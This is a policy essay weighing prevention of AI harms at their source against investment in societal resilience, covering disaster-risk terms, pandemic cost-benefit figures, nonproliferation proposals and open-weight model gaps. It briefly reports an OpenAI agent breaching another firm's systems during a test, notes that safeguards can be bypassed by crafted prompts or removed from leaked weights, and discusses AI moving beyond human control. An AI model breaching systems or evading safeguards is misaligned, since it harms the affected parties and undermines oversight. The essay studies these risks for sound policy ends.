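# Preparedness or prevention: what disaster risk reduction evidence implies for investment in AI resilience

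## What it means to prevent a disaster or prepare for one

AI resilience is a society's ability to resist harm from artificial intelligence (AI), keep working through the harm it cannot resist, and then recover and adapt. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies committed large sums to it in 2026. The idea draws heavily on disaster risk reduction, the work that engineers, planners and emergency services do before a flood, earthquake or epidemic to reduce the harm it would cause, such as by writing building codes and running warning systems.

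Suppose a funder has $100 million and worries that someone will use an AI system to help make a dangerous virus. The money could pay for methods that keep AI systems from giving that help. It could also pay for air filtration, disease surveillance and vaccine stockpiles, which would limit an outbreak however it started. Some people would prioritize stopping the danger at its source, others would prioritize resilience, and others would calculate a mix of the two. To compare these options, the funder needs to know what counts as preventing a disaster and what counts as preparing for one, but disaster specialists and AI specialists draw that line in different places.

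### How disaster specialists divide the work

Disaster specialists distinguish a hazard, the natural or human-made process or event that can cause harm, from the damage it does. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines exposure as the presence of people, housing and other assets in hazard-prone areas, and vulnerability as the conditions that make them susceptible to damage. An earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard but not a disaster, because nothing is exposed to it. With a new virus, the people who share air with a carrier are exposed, and their lack of immunity is part of their vulnerability. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) also considers the capacity of institutions and communities to manage risk. UNDP's *From recovery to resilience* (2025) puts losses linked to natural hazards at an average of $202 billion a year, and cites an estimate that the real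 figure could be closer to $2.3 trillion.

The common terms for acting on these risks come from the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), which the Assembly adopted in February 2017. Prevention means "activities and measures to avoid existing and new disaster risks", in the UN wording that the disaster centre CESDRR reproduces. Mitigation lessens the damage from a hazardous event, for instance through stronger buildings. Preparedness is the knowledge and capacity that governments, organisations and individuals build to anticipate, respond to and recover from a disaster. UNDRR's *Preparedness*, a glossary entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, gives contingency planning and stockpiling supplies as examples. Response is what people do immediately before, during and just after the event to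 save lives and meet basic needs. Recovery restores livelihoods, health and property. Disaster agencies hope it will also leave a place safer than it was, an aim known as "build back better". ODM's *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, the glossary of Dominica's disaster office, describes this as using reconstruction to increase resilience.

Two of these terms, including "prevention", become confusing outside the disaster field. According to the annotation that CESDRR reproduces, prevention in the UN sense works by reducing vulnerability and exposure until the risk is gone. It usually leaves the hazard unchanged. A town that bans building on its flood plain has prevented a flood disaster in this sense, although the river still rises. Disaster planners have little choice about this, because nobody can stop an earthquake. But people build AI systems and can decide not to, so they can also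 act on the hazard itself. "Prevention at the source" means stopping the hazard from arising or spreading.

"Mitigation" is an even more confusing term, because in climate policy it means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which is action at the source, while in disaster work it means reducing the harm a disaster does. It is best left out of arguments about AI.

Resilience is the broadest of the terms. The UN defines it, as quoted in PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z*, as the ability of a community exposed to hazards to resist, absorb, adapt to and recover from their effects. Preparedness is one way to increase resilience, along with household savings and sound buildings.

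Economists compare measures using two quantities. Expected annual loss is the yearly chance of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause, so a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss comes to $100 million a year. The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of a measure's benefits, including the losses it avoids, divided by the present value of its cost.

### The chain from an AI system to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal chain with five links, which is useful for seeing where a funder could intervene. Someone develops an AI capability; the capability diffuses as various users get access to it; someone uses it in a way that could cause harm; an initial harm follows; and that harm leads to a wider impact, measured, for example, in lives, money or damage to national security.

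Measures aimed at the first two links change what AI systems can do or who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions, and they are the AI equivalent of prevention at the source. Measures aimed at later links are adaptation, which takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the harm. Adaptation has three forms: avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence tries to stop harmful use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage after that harm occurs.

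Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write personalised fraudulent emails to a company's staff. Hiding staff contact details is avoidance, training staff to spot such emails is defence, and planting false documents on the company's servers, so that a thief sells worthless secrets, is remedy. The same three categories apply to dangers as different as an engineered outbreak and mass job loss.

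| Link in the chain | Engineered outbreak | Mass job loss | What can act just before this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can guide laboratory work on viruses | A company trains a model that can do most office tasks | Changing what developers build |
| Diffusion | The public gains access to the model | Employers can buy the model for less than a salary | Limiting who gets access |
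| Use | Someone follows its advice to make a pathogen | Employers replace staff with it | Avoidance |
| Initial harm | The pathogen infects its first victims | Workers lose their jobs | Defence |
| Impact | Deaths, overwhelmed hospitals, lost output | Lost income, debt, political unrest | Remedy |

In the outbreak case, a developer could act at the source by removing virology knowledge from the model, or by offering the model only through an online service that filters requests. Checks on who buys laboratory materials would be avoidance. Clean indoor air would be defence, since a released pathogen would infect fewer people. Contact tracing and stockpiled vaccines would be remedy.

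The job-loss case is different from the third link onward. No one intends harm, though Bernardi and colleagues' definition of "use" still covers the case, since it includes conduct with a worrying likelihood of unintended harm as well as deliberate misuse. But the harmful use is also what makes the technology valuable, so a measure that blocks it gives up the gains too. Avoidance might be a tax that makes replacing staff less attractive, and defence might be retraining people for other posts before their employer automates the old ones. Remedy could in principle be complete, whereas no payment can make up for a death in an epidemic. Bernardi and colleagues point out that compensation larger than a worker's former pay would leave that worker financially better off.

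Bernardi and colleagues class criminal penalties as avoidance, although courts impose them after the harm. Their reason is that the threat of punishment influences people who are deciding whether to act.

The boundaries also depend on what the analyst chooses as the "initial harm". Bernardi and colleagues admit that any real case has a huge number of causal steps, which can be mapped onto the framework in several equally valid ways. Suppose a laboratory tests sewage and finds a new virus after a few dozen infections. The test counts as remedy if the initial harm is the first infection, but as defence if the initial harm is an epidemic. They advise choosing one harm of interest and working outwards from it.

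### Where the source lies

DNA synthesis screening shows how much such choices can matter. Commercial suppliers make DNA to order from sequences that customers send. Screening means checking each order for dangerous sequences, and often checking the customer as well, before making anything. Is that prevention or resilience?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, counts screening as resilience. It groups resilience measures by whether they resist a shock, absorb it, or help a society recover or adapt. Screening falls under "resist", which covers measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of a shock before it occurs. Early detection networks fall under "absorb", and stockpiled vaccines under "recover". Yet a specialist in epidemics would call screening prevention, because if it works, the attacker never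 gets the material and there is no outbreak.

Screening DNA orders can correctly be described as either prevention or preparedness, depending on what is taken as the source of danger. If the source is the AI model, screening comes late, because the model exists, people have access to it, and someone has already tried to use it. If the source is the pathogen, screening comes as early as any measure can. Under Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, screening counts as avoidance, which includes limiting a user's access to the key resources that a harmful activity requires, because made-to-order DNA is such a resource.

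If screening turns out to be cheap and very effective, the same data will show resilience beating prevention or the reverse, depending on which category an analyst puts screening in. To avoid this, "the source" in any question about AI should mean the AI system, and prevention at the source should cover only the development and diffusion links. Screening is then avoidance. It belongs to resilience in the broad sense because it leaves the AI system unchanged, but it is not preparedness, which is capacity built beforehand to detect, withstand, respond to and recover from a harmful event.

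Treating avoidance separately is useful because it lowers the chance of the event, the first term in expected annual loss, while remedy lowers the size of the loss and defence can do either. Evidence that vaccine stockpiles or flood warnings pay off therefore shows little about screening, even though all three can be called resilience.

Some measures are awkward to classify. A law that forbids employers to automate certain jobs is avoidance, because it doesn't change the AI system or its availability. If a developer refuses to sell the same system to those employers, workers might notice no difference, but this is prevention at the source because it limits diffusion.

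### The money at stake

Funding for AI resilience was modest until recently. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, and up to £4 million in grants from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems. They compared these sums with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. They also found little concrete evidence on whether most resilience measures work against AI risks.

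The largest pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI. It has promised a combined $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), the foundation's chair, Taylor, said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. Neither figure shows how much will go to AI resilience.

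Zaremba, who heads the resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was then finalising more than $130 million in grants in four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The model safety work covers independent testing and research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), and much of it is prevention at the source. The biological work also combines prevention with preparedness, since it aims both to keep materials and expertise from attackers and to improve detection, protective equipment and air cleaning. A separate programme covers AI's economic effects, which Zaremba regards as part of the wider resilience agenda.

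SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received a $17.2 million grant to detect new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. The method is pathogen-agnostic, meaning it can detect many pathogens, known or unknown, whereas older tests look only for specific ones. The grant should cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three, but SecureBio says a system that could protect a whole country would cost significantly more. SecureBio also evaluates OpenAI's models for biological risk. It says the grant can fund only the detection work and does not limit what SecureBio publishes.

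Other parts of the OpenAI Foundation have spent at least as much. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, on top of $100 million in life-science grants in April. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) reports that another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits.

OpenAI the company also committed $1 billion in September to the cyberdefence of essential services, starting in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that the company had faced closer scrutiny since July, when one of its AI agents breached the systems of another firm, Hugging Face, during a test.

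The British government has a programme with a similar purpose. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for cyberdefence and £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The biosecurity and cyberdefence money is mostly for resilience. The institute's testing is closer to preventing harm at its source, because it can inform decisions about which systems to release. Resilience therefore receives roughly two and a half times as much. The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. Its mission, in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), includes preventing biological threats, but its first two tasks are earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, which are defence and remedy. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million between them.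 Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the companies' share consists of credits, model access and technical support rather than cash, and that the government did not say over what period it will spend its own £100 million.

Job loss gets far less money, with £10 million a year in the same British package to study how AI will reshape work. The comparison is a little unfair, because unemployment insurance would absorb much of an economic shock but isn't counted as AI spending. UNDP makes the same complaint about disaster budgets, where counting only the lines labelled "disaster risk reduction" leaves out the safety nets and routine maintenance that provide much of the protection.

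## The case for stopping the danger at its source

Much of the new resilience money pays for measures designed on the assumption that dangerous AI systems, or pathogens made with their help, will exist. Some people argue for funding prevention at the source first. Public health researchers have made this argument in detail for viruses that pass from animals to people, and several writers on AI have made similar arguments.

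Some harms grow quickly, which makes them easier to stop at the start. If infections with a new virus double every three days, one case becomes about a thousand in a month and about a million in two. Preventing the first infection takes one successful action, but a month later health workers would have to find and isolate about a thousand people. Other harms can't be reversed, such as deaths or the spread of a computer file that thousands of people have copied. Preparedness does better against harms that stay in one place and that money can repair, such as a flooded high street.

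Preventing an event also removes the need to respond to it. Hospitals do not fill up, and officials do not have to make good decisions quickly with poor information. Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022) emphasize this in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, drawing the lesson from COVID-19 that "no amount of technology can save us from poor governance" once an epidemic is under way.

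Prevention also protects everyone. A vaccine stockpile mainly protects the country that owns it, but stopping a virus before it infects anyone protects even countries that cannot afford a stockpile. Governments neglect prevention partly because a country that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit and would still benefit if other countries paid instead.

The last premise, that prevention costs little compared with the losses, needs numbers, and Bernstein and colleagues supply them.

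### What it would cost to prevent pandemics at the source

Spillover is the moment when a zoonotic disease passes from animals to people. Bernstein and colleagues objected that prominent pandemic plans began only after spillover. A 2020 report from the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, run jointly by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, did not mention preventing it. Bernstein and colleagues proposed better surveillance of the viruses that animals carry and pass on, tighter control of the wildlife trade, and much less deforestation, since clearing forests brings people into contact with wild animals.

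They put the cost at roughly $20 billion a year, using these estimates:

| Measure | Low estimate ($ billion a year) | High estimate ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Closing China's wildlife farms | 19 | 19 |
| Halving deforestation where new infections tend to emerge | 1.53 | 9.59 |
| Reducing spillover from livestock | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Monitoring the wildlife trade | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Discovering unknown animal viruses | 0.12 | 0.34 |
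| Detecting and controlling early outbreaks | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Total | 21.6 | 30.8 |

Even the low estimates add up to more than $20 billion, and the midpoints come to about $26 billion. The most likely explanation is a deduction for climate benefits. In a 2020 paper in *Science*, much of the same team subtracted about $4 billion a year for the carbon that surviving forests would store. The last measure in the table covers testing, isolating and quarantining the first people infected, so it is preparedness rather than prevention, but it makes up only about 1% of the total.

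Bernstein and colleagues estimated the damage by listing every new animal virus since 1918 that had killed at least ten people and fitting a statistical distribution to the death rates. At today's population, the distribution gives an average of 3.3 million deaths a year. They valued each death by what people would pay to avoid the risk, which ranges from $107,000 to $6.4 million depending on a country's wealth. This puts the loss between about $350 billion and $21 trillion a year.

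They also counted lost income. They took the average loss from an outbreak as 0.6% of world income, or $522 billion. They had counted 28 outbreaks since 1950, or about 0.4 a year, so the expected loss is $212 billion a year. Adding the low value for deaths brings the total to $562 billion a year.

### How much damage prevention would have to avert

The $20 billion of measures would have a benefit-cost ratio of 28 only if they stopped every outbreak, because the benefit of a measure is the damage it averts and $562 billion is the total damage. The headline of *Primary Pandemic Prevention Costs 5% of Lives Lost Every Year*, a summary by Bernstein's institution, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, could lead readers to count the full $562 billion as the benefit.

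Bernstein and colleagues do not estimate how many outbreaks their measures would stop. They work out what would follow if extreme outbreaks became 10% less likely (300,000 lives saved a year) or if all outbreaks became half as frequent (1.6 million), but these are illustrations. It is more useful to ask how much of the damage the measures must avert to cover their cost. On the main figures this break-even point is 20 divided by 562, or about 3.6%. It moves a great deal with the assumptions:

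| Damage counted | Annual damage | Break-even at $20 billion | Break-even at $26 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at the low value, plus lost income | $562 billion | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| Deaths at the low value only | $350 billion | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Deaths and income, leaving out the 1918 influenza | $252 billion | 7.9% | 10% |
| Deaths only, leaving out the 1918 influenza | $40 billion | 50% | 66% |
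| Deaths at the high value, plus lost income | $21 trillion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Bernstein and colleagues write that even a 1% reduction in risk would be cost-effective. On their low figures it would not be, because $20 billion of spending would avert $5.6 billion of damage. The claim holds only if total damage exceeds $2 trillion a year, which requires valuing the average life at more than about $540,000. That value is well within their range, so the claim may be right, but it depends on using a higher value of life than their low figures do.

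Some rows count only deaths because the lost-income figure is doubtful. That figure, 0.6%, comes from *Pandemic risk* (2018) by Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers, where it is the expected yearly loss from influenza pandemics, including the value of lost lives. Bernstein and colleagues use it as the income lost in one average outbreak, then add the value of lost lives to it.

The 1918 influenza matters even more. It killed about 50 million people when the world had 1.8 billion, and the same death rate today would kill more than 200 million. Leaving it out cuts the expected deaths from 3.3 million a year to 0.4 million. Bernstein and colleagues have a good reason to include it, since a calculation without rare catastrophes will understate the risk. But influenza pandemics probably start in poultry, pigs and wild waterfowl, and the paper identifies large pig and poultry farms as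 the likeliest place for pandemic strains to form. The livestock measures account for less than 3% of the cost. Most of the money would go to closing wildlife farms and protecting forests, which may hardly affect influenza, the source of most of the expected deaths.

Bernstein and colleagues admit that they would like more certainty that the measures would avert even 4% of the damage. They cite research that ties past outbreaks to deforestation, and cases such as the Nipah virus, which passed from bats to pigs to people on a Malaysian farm at the edge of a forest. They also show that governments can protect forests. Brazil spent about $1 billion a year and cut deforestation in the Amazon, at roughly $650 for each hectare saved. But this evidence does not include a measured fall in spillover after a government acted, so the 4% figure is so far a guess, though it may well be achievable.

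But a funder need not pay for the whole package. Without the largest item, closing China's wildlife farms, it costs between $2.6 billion and $11.8 billion a year and would break even at between 0.5% and 2.1% of the $562 billion. China has already taken on part of that item by permanently banning the eating of most wild land animals in February 2020, although it still allows the trade for fur, medicine, pets and research. Protecting forests also benefits the climate and wildlife, which would justify some of the spending even if it never stopped a virus.

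The paper makes a good case that the world spends too little on preventing spillover, but it does not show that prevention is a better use of money than preparedness, because it never compares the two. Any measure that costs a few billion dollars, including vaccines and disease surveillance, looks cheap next to $562 billion.

### Smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is the best historical evidence for acting at the source. When the WHO intensified its campaign in 1967, the disease infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about 2 million. Vaccinators at first tried to immunise most of each population, but later learned they could stop transmission with far fewer doses by finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it. The last natural infection was in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

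*Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), the official history by Frank Fenner, Donald Henderson and colleagues, estimates that the eradication campaign from 1967 cost about $300 million. International donors paid roughly a third, and the affected countries paid the rest. The book estimates the savings at more than $1 billion a year, so the campaign recovered its cost within about four months of finishing. Much of the saving came from ending vaccination and quarantine checks, which countries no longer needed once the disease was gone.

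The benefits of eradicating smallpox are documented, which makes them much stronger evidence than the forecasts for spillover. But smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It infected only humans, its rash was easy to recognise, people rarely passed it on before they felt ill, and one dose of a heat-stable vaccine gave long protection. The viruses that concern Bernstein and colleagues live in wild animals and mostly have no vaccine. Poliovirus also depends on human hosts, but the campaign to eradicate it missed the 2000 target that the WHO set in 1988, because most people infected with polio have no symptoms.

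The smallpox campaign also combined preparedness with prevention. Health workers used vaccination and outbreak tracking, which are standard preparedness tools, until no source of infection was left.

Eradicating smallpox did not remove the danger completely. In 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold samples. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail, for about $100,000. Because countries stopped vaccinating, most people alive today have no immunity to smallpox, so a deliberate release would do more damage than in 1970. Several governments keep vaccine stockpiles for this reason.

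### Limiting who can use dangerous technology

The source of a natural virus is a forest or a farm, but when the danger is a technology that people could misuse, acting at the source means restricting the technology or those people.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a general argument for stopping danger at its source. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If only one adult in a million wanted to use such a weapon, that would still be nearly 6,000 people, and rescue services could not keep up with the attacks.

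Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will at some point reach capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it changes how it governs itself. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation. The changes he considers include slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, much stronger global governance, and policing good enough to stop almost any individual in time. In his extreme version of such policing, everyone wears a device that monitors them constantly.

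Bostrom claims only that nobody can be confident that no black ball exists. He also doubts that the world could halt technological development in general, and accepts that mass surveillance could help a tyranny entrench itself. That risk is a problem for the premise that prevention is cheap, because the main harm would be to people's freedom, which a calculation in dollars would miss.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes narrower restrictions that would keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorist groups and small hostile states. Its three sets of controls are modelled on those that keep uranium and nerve-agent ingredients from terrorists.

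Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips and track where each one goes. The chips could report their location and switch off if smuggled abroad. Developers would guard their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a model. Companies that offer AI as a service would train it to refuse dangerous requests. They would filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities before giving fuller access to some, such as virologists. Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

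The ban on publishing weights draws on the strongest premise in the case for source control, which is that some actions cannot be undone. A company can cut off a customer who misuses an online service, but it cannot withdraw weights that people have downloaded, and those people can remove the safeguards.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that no company could realistically protect its weights from a superpower's spies, and that trying could take years and would drive out the many Chinese researchers at American companies. They also accept that chip controls would reduce smuggling but not end it. They compare the safeguards on models to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others must cover.

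Their case for controlling chips rests on evidence that the computing power used to train a model predicts more than 90% of the variation in its abilities. This is good reason to think that a terrorist group could not train a leading model of its own, but weaker reason to think that chip controls would stop the group from running a model that someone else had trained and published, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Critics call the scheme brittle because it depends heavily on nobody publishing dangerous weights.

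The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) reaches a similar position by a different argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he asks whether AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the car, and he thinks most of the economic evidence suggests that it is. US unemployment was below 5% in May 2026, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable.

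Thompson worries about other risks. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists whose view Thompson was testing, summarise Thompson's argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. In their summary, AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops abilities that even its developers did not expect, and this justifies restricting what companies can release. The argument has some force against preparedness, because it is hard to prepare for a danger that nobody has foreseen. But unexpected abilities also make prevention harder, since a government has to decide which models to block before anyone knows what they can do. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that Thompson leaves the restrictions vague.

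### Limiting how capable AI systems become

AI companies have begun to propose limits on the systems themselves. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

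Advocates of limits on superintelligence argue that giving AI good intentions may not be enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their view that, even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, no one could recover from that loss of control, so preparing for the aftermath would be pointless.

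Altman and Brockman concede that limits put a company at a disadvantage if it adopts them alone. They say that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

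Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. OpenAI has also accepted that the capabilities of today's leading models will spread well beyond a few companies, including through open models. A limit that only the leading companies observe would delay that spread, and the benefit would depend on how people used the extra time.

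The proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. It describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from large amounts of text. It does not cover the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, welcomes the idea of shared limits but warns that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could game it, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

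In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap would leave out. Among models with published weights, those with the same perplexity improved over time at 52% of the speed of the best models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so an ability that would otherwise have arrived in a year would take up to about 23 months.

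Limiting access to a virologist-level model can keep it from terrorists, but it does not protect an office worker's job, because the employer who replaces that worker is a legitimate customer. A cap on capability could delay the job losses, but it would also delay the medicines and new businesses that Altman and Brockman give as reasons to keep building smarter AI.

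## The case for putting societal resilience first

People who would put resilience first mostly accept that AI could help someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid. They doubt that anyone can keep that help out of the wrong hands for long, and they worry about what governments would have to do to try. Some want resilience alongside controls on AI systems, while others would make it the main strategy against misuse.

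Most arguments for putting societal resilience first combine the claim that control at the source will fail with the claim that resilience will work. Each claim needs its own evidence. Even if terrorists will get hold of a dangerous model whatever governments do, hospitals and water companies may not be able to protect themselves in time.

### Why control gets harder

Bernardi and colleagues start from the falling cost of training AI. By one estimate, the computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had. A government that set out in 2020 to supervise every model of that size would have begun with very few developers and had 29 to supervise, in several countries, by 2024.

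Safeguards on the models also fail. Some developers leave them out, as the French company Mistral has done with some of its models. People without a model's weights cannot remove its safeguards, but they can often get around them with cleverly written prompts. Weights can leak, as when Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Even safeguards that work block good uses. For example, a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

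Falling costs defeat some kinds of control but not others. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets in the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any given time, which need enormous computing clusters that a government can find and watch. A fixed-capability target concerns one ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, and that ability keeps getting cheaper. Toner writes that a task often goes from needing a world-class cluster to running on a gaming chip in only a couple of years.

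She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium. Governments could track the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason that would hold even if costs stopped falling. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that harm often depends on facts that a request to a model does not contain. The same persuasive email may be marketing or fraud. They would therefore put the main defences at later stages, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. This argument is strong for fraud and much of hacking, but weaker for pathogens, because few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily, and a developer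 can check the identity of those who do.

### What permanent control would require

In their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone steals a model's weights, or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the protection disappears all at once, and the damage is greater if no other defences are in place. Resilience spreads defences across many organisations, so one failure matters less.

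Advocates of putting resilience first also expect controls on AI to grow. Export controls on chips would not be enough, since people can download capable models or rent access to them. To close those routes, a government would need to license developers, restrict open models, and eventually decide what AI research people may publish. Nuclear controls needed international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The advocates think that AI has no such bottleneck, that new technologies with similar dangers will follow it, and that powers a government took for AI would tend to become permanent.

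The advocates' best precedent is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed access for itself to encrypted data, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled most of this back, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. The precedent shows that a government can badly misjudge a technology it fears, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that, unlike encryption, could kill millions of people in one use.

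The prediction that controls will escalate assumes that governments would try to hold a capability back indefinitely. Many supporters of nonproliferation do not want that, and Toner reports that, when pressed, they often want a delay of a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls as a modest measure and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time. The two sides disagree mainly about permanent control.

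### Using the delay

Toner proposes instead that defenders use the adaptation buffer, the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. By then they know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They could train the operators of power grids and water systems, build the newest models into security software, and plan for recovery from a large cyberattack. For outbreaks, Toner suggests measures such as stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease detection.

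Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide release, for instance by keeping their best models private, which Toner supports. They can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, through trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Toner's plan therefore depends on some control at the source, because there would be no buffer to use if nobody held anything back.

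### How long the buffers are now

Researchers usually estimate a buffer by comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a closed model had first reached it. Epoch AI, a research institute, made a similar comparison with its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete.

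Three groups have examined hacking ability, where the stakes are clearer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 70 short tasks and a set of simulated company networks that a model must break into unaided. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), produced *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's data.

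| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

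Kapoor and Narayanan were right to put the gap between leading closed models and open-weight models at a few months. In hacking, the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. In general ability there is no clear trend, as Raschka puts the gap at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026.

The averages hide some variation. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking when the British and American institutes tested it together, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI also warns that its figures cannot be used to predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The true buffer may be longer than the table suggests because companies may reach a given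 score privately, months before they release anything, but that time helps defenders only if the companies tell them.

Evidence also supports Toner's point about cost. Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released about five months later, performed similarly on AISI's short hacking tasks. On the tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

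But all of these gaps arose while it was legal to publish a model's weights. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and decided against it. The figures show that leading companies cannot contain a capability by keeping their own models private. Nobody has tried the international ban that Hendrycks and colleagues want, so the figures do not show that it would fail.

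The best open-weight model is Chinese, so a ban by the United States alone would leave the gap at about three months. If only China stopped publishing, the best remaining model would be Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind, and the gap would roughly double to six months. To add years to the gap, a ban would have to include both countries, and probably others.

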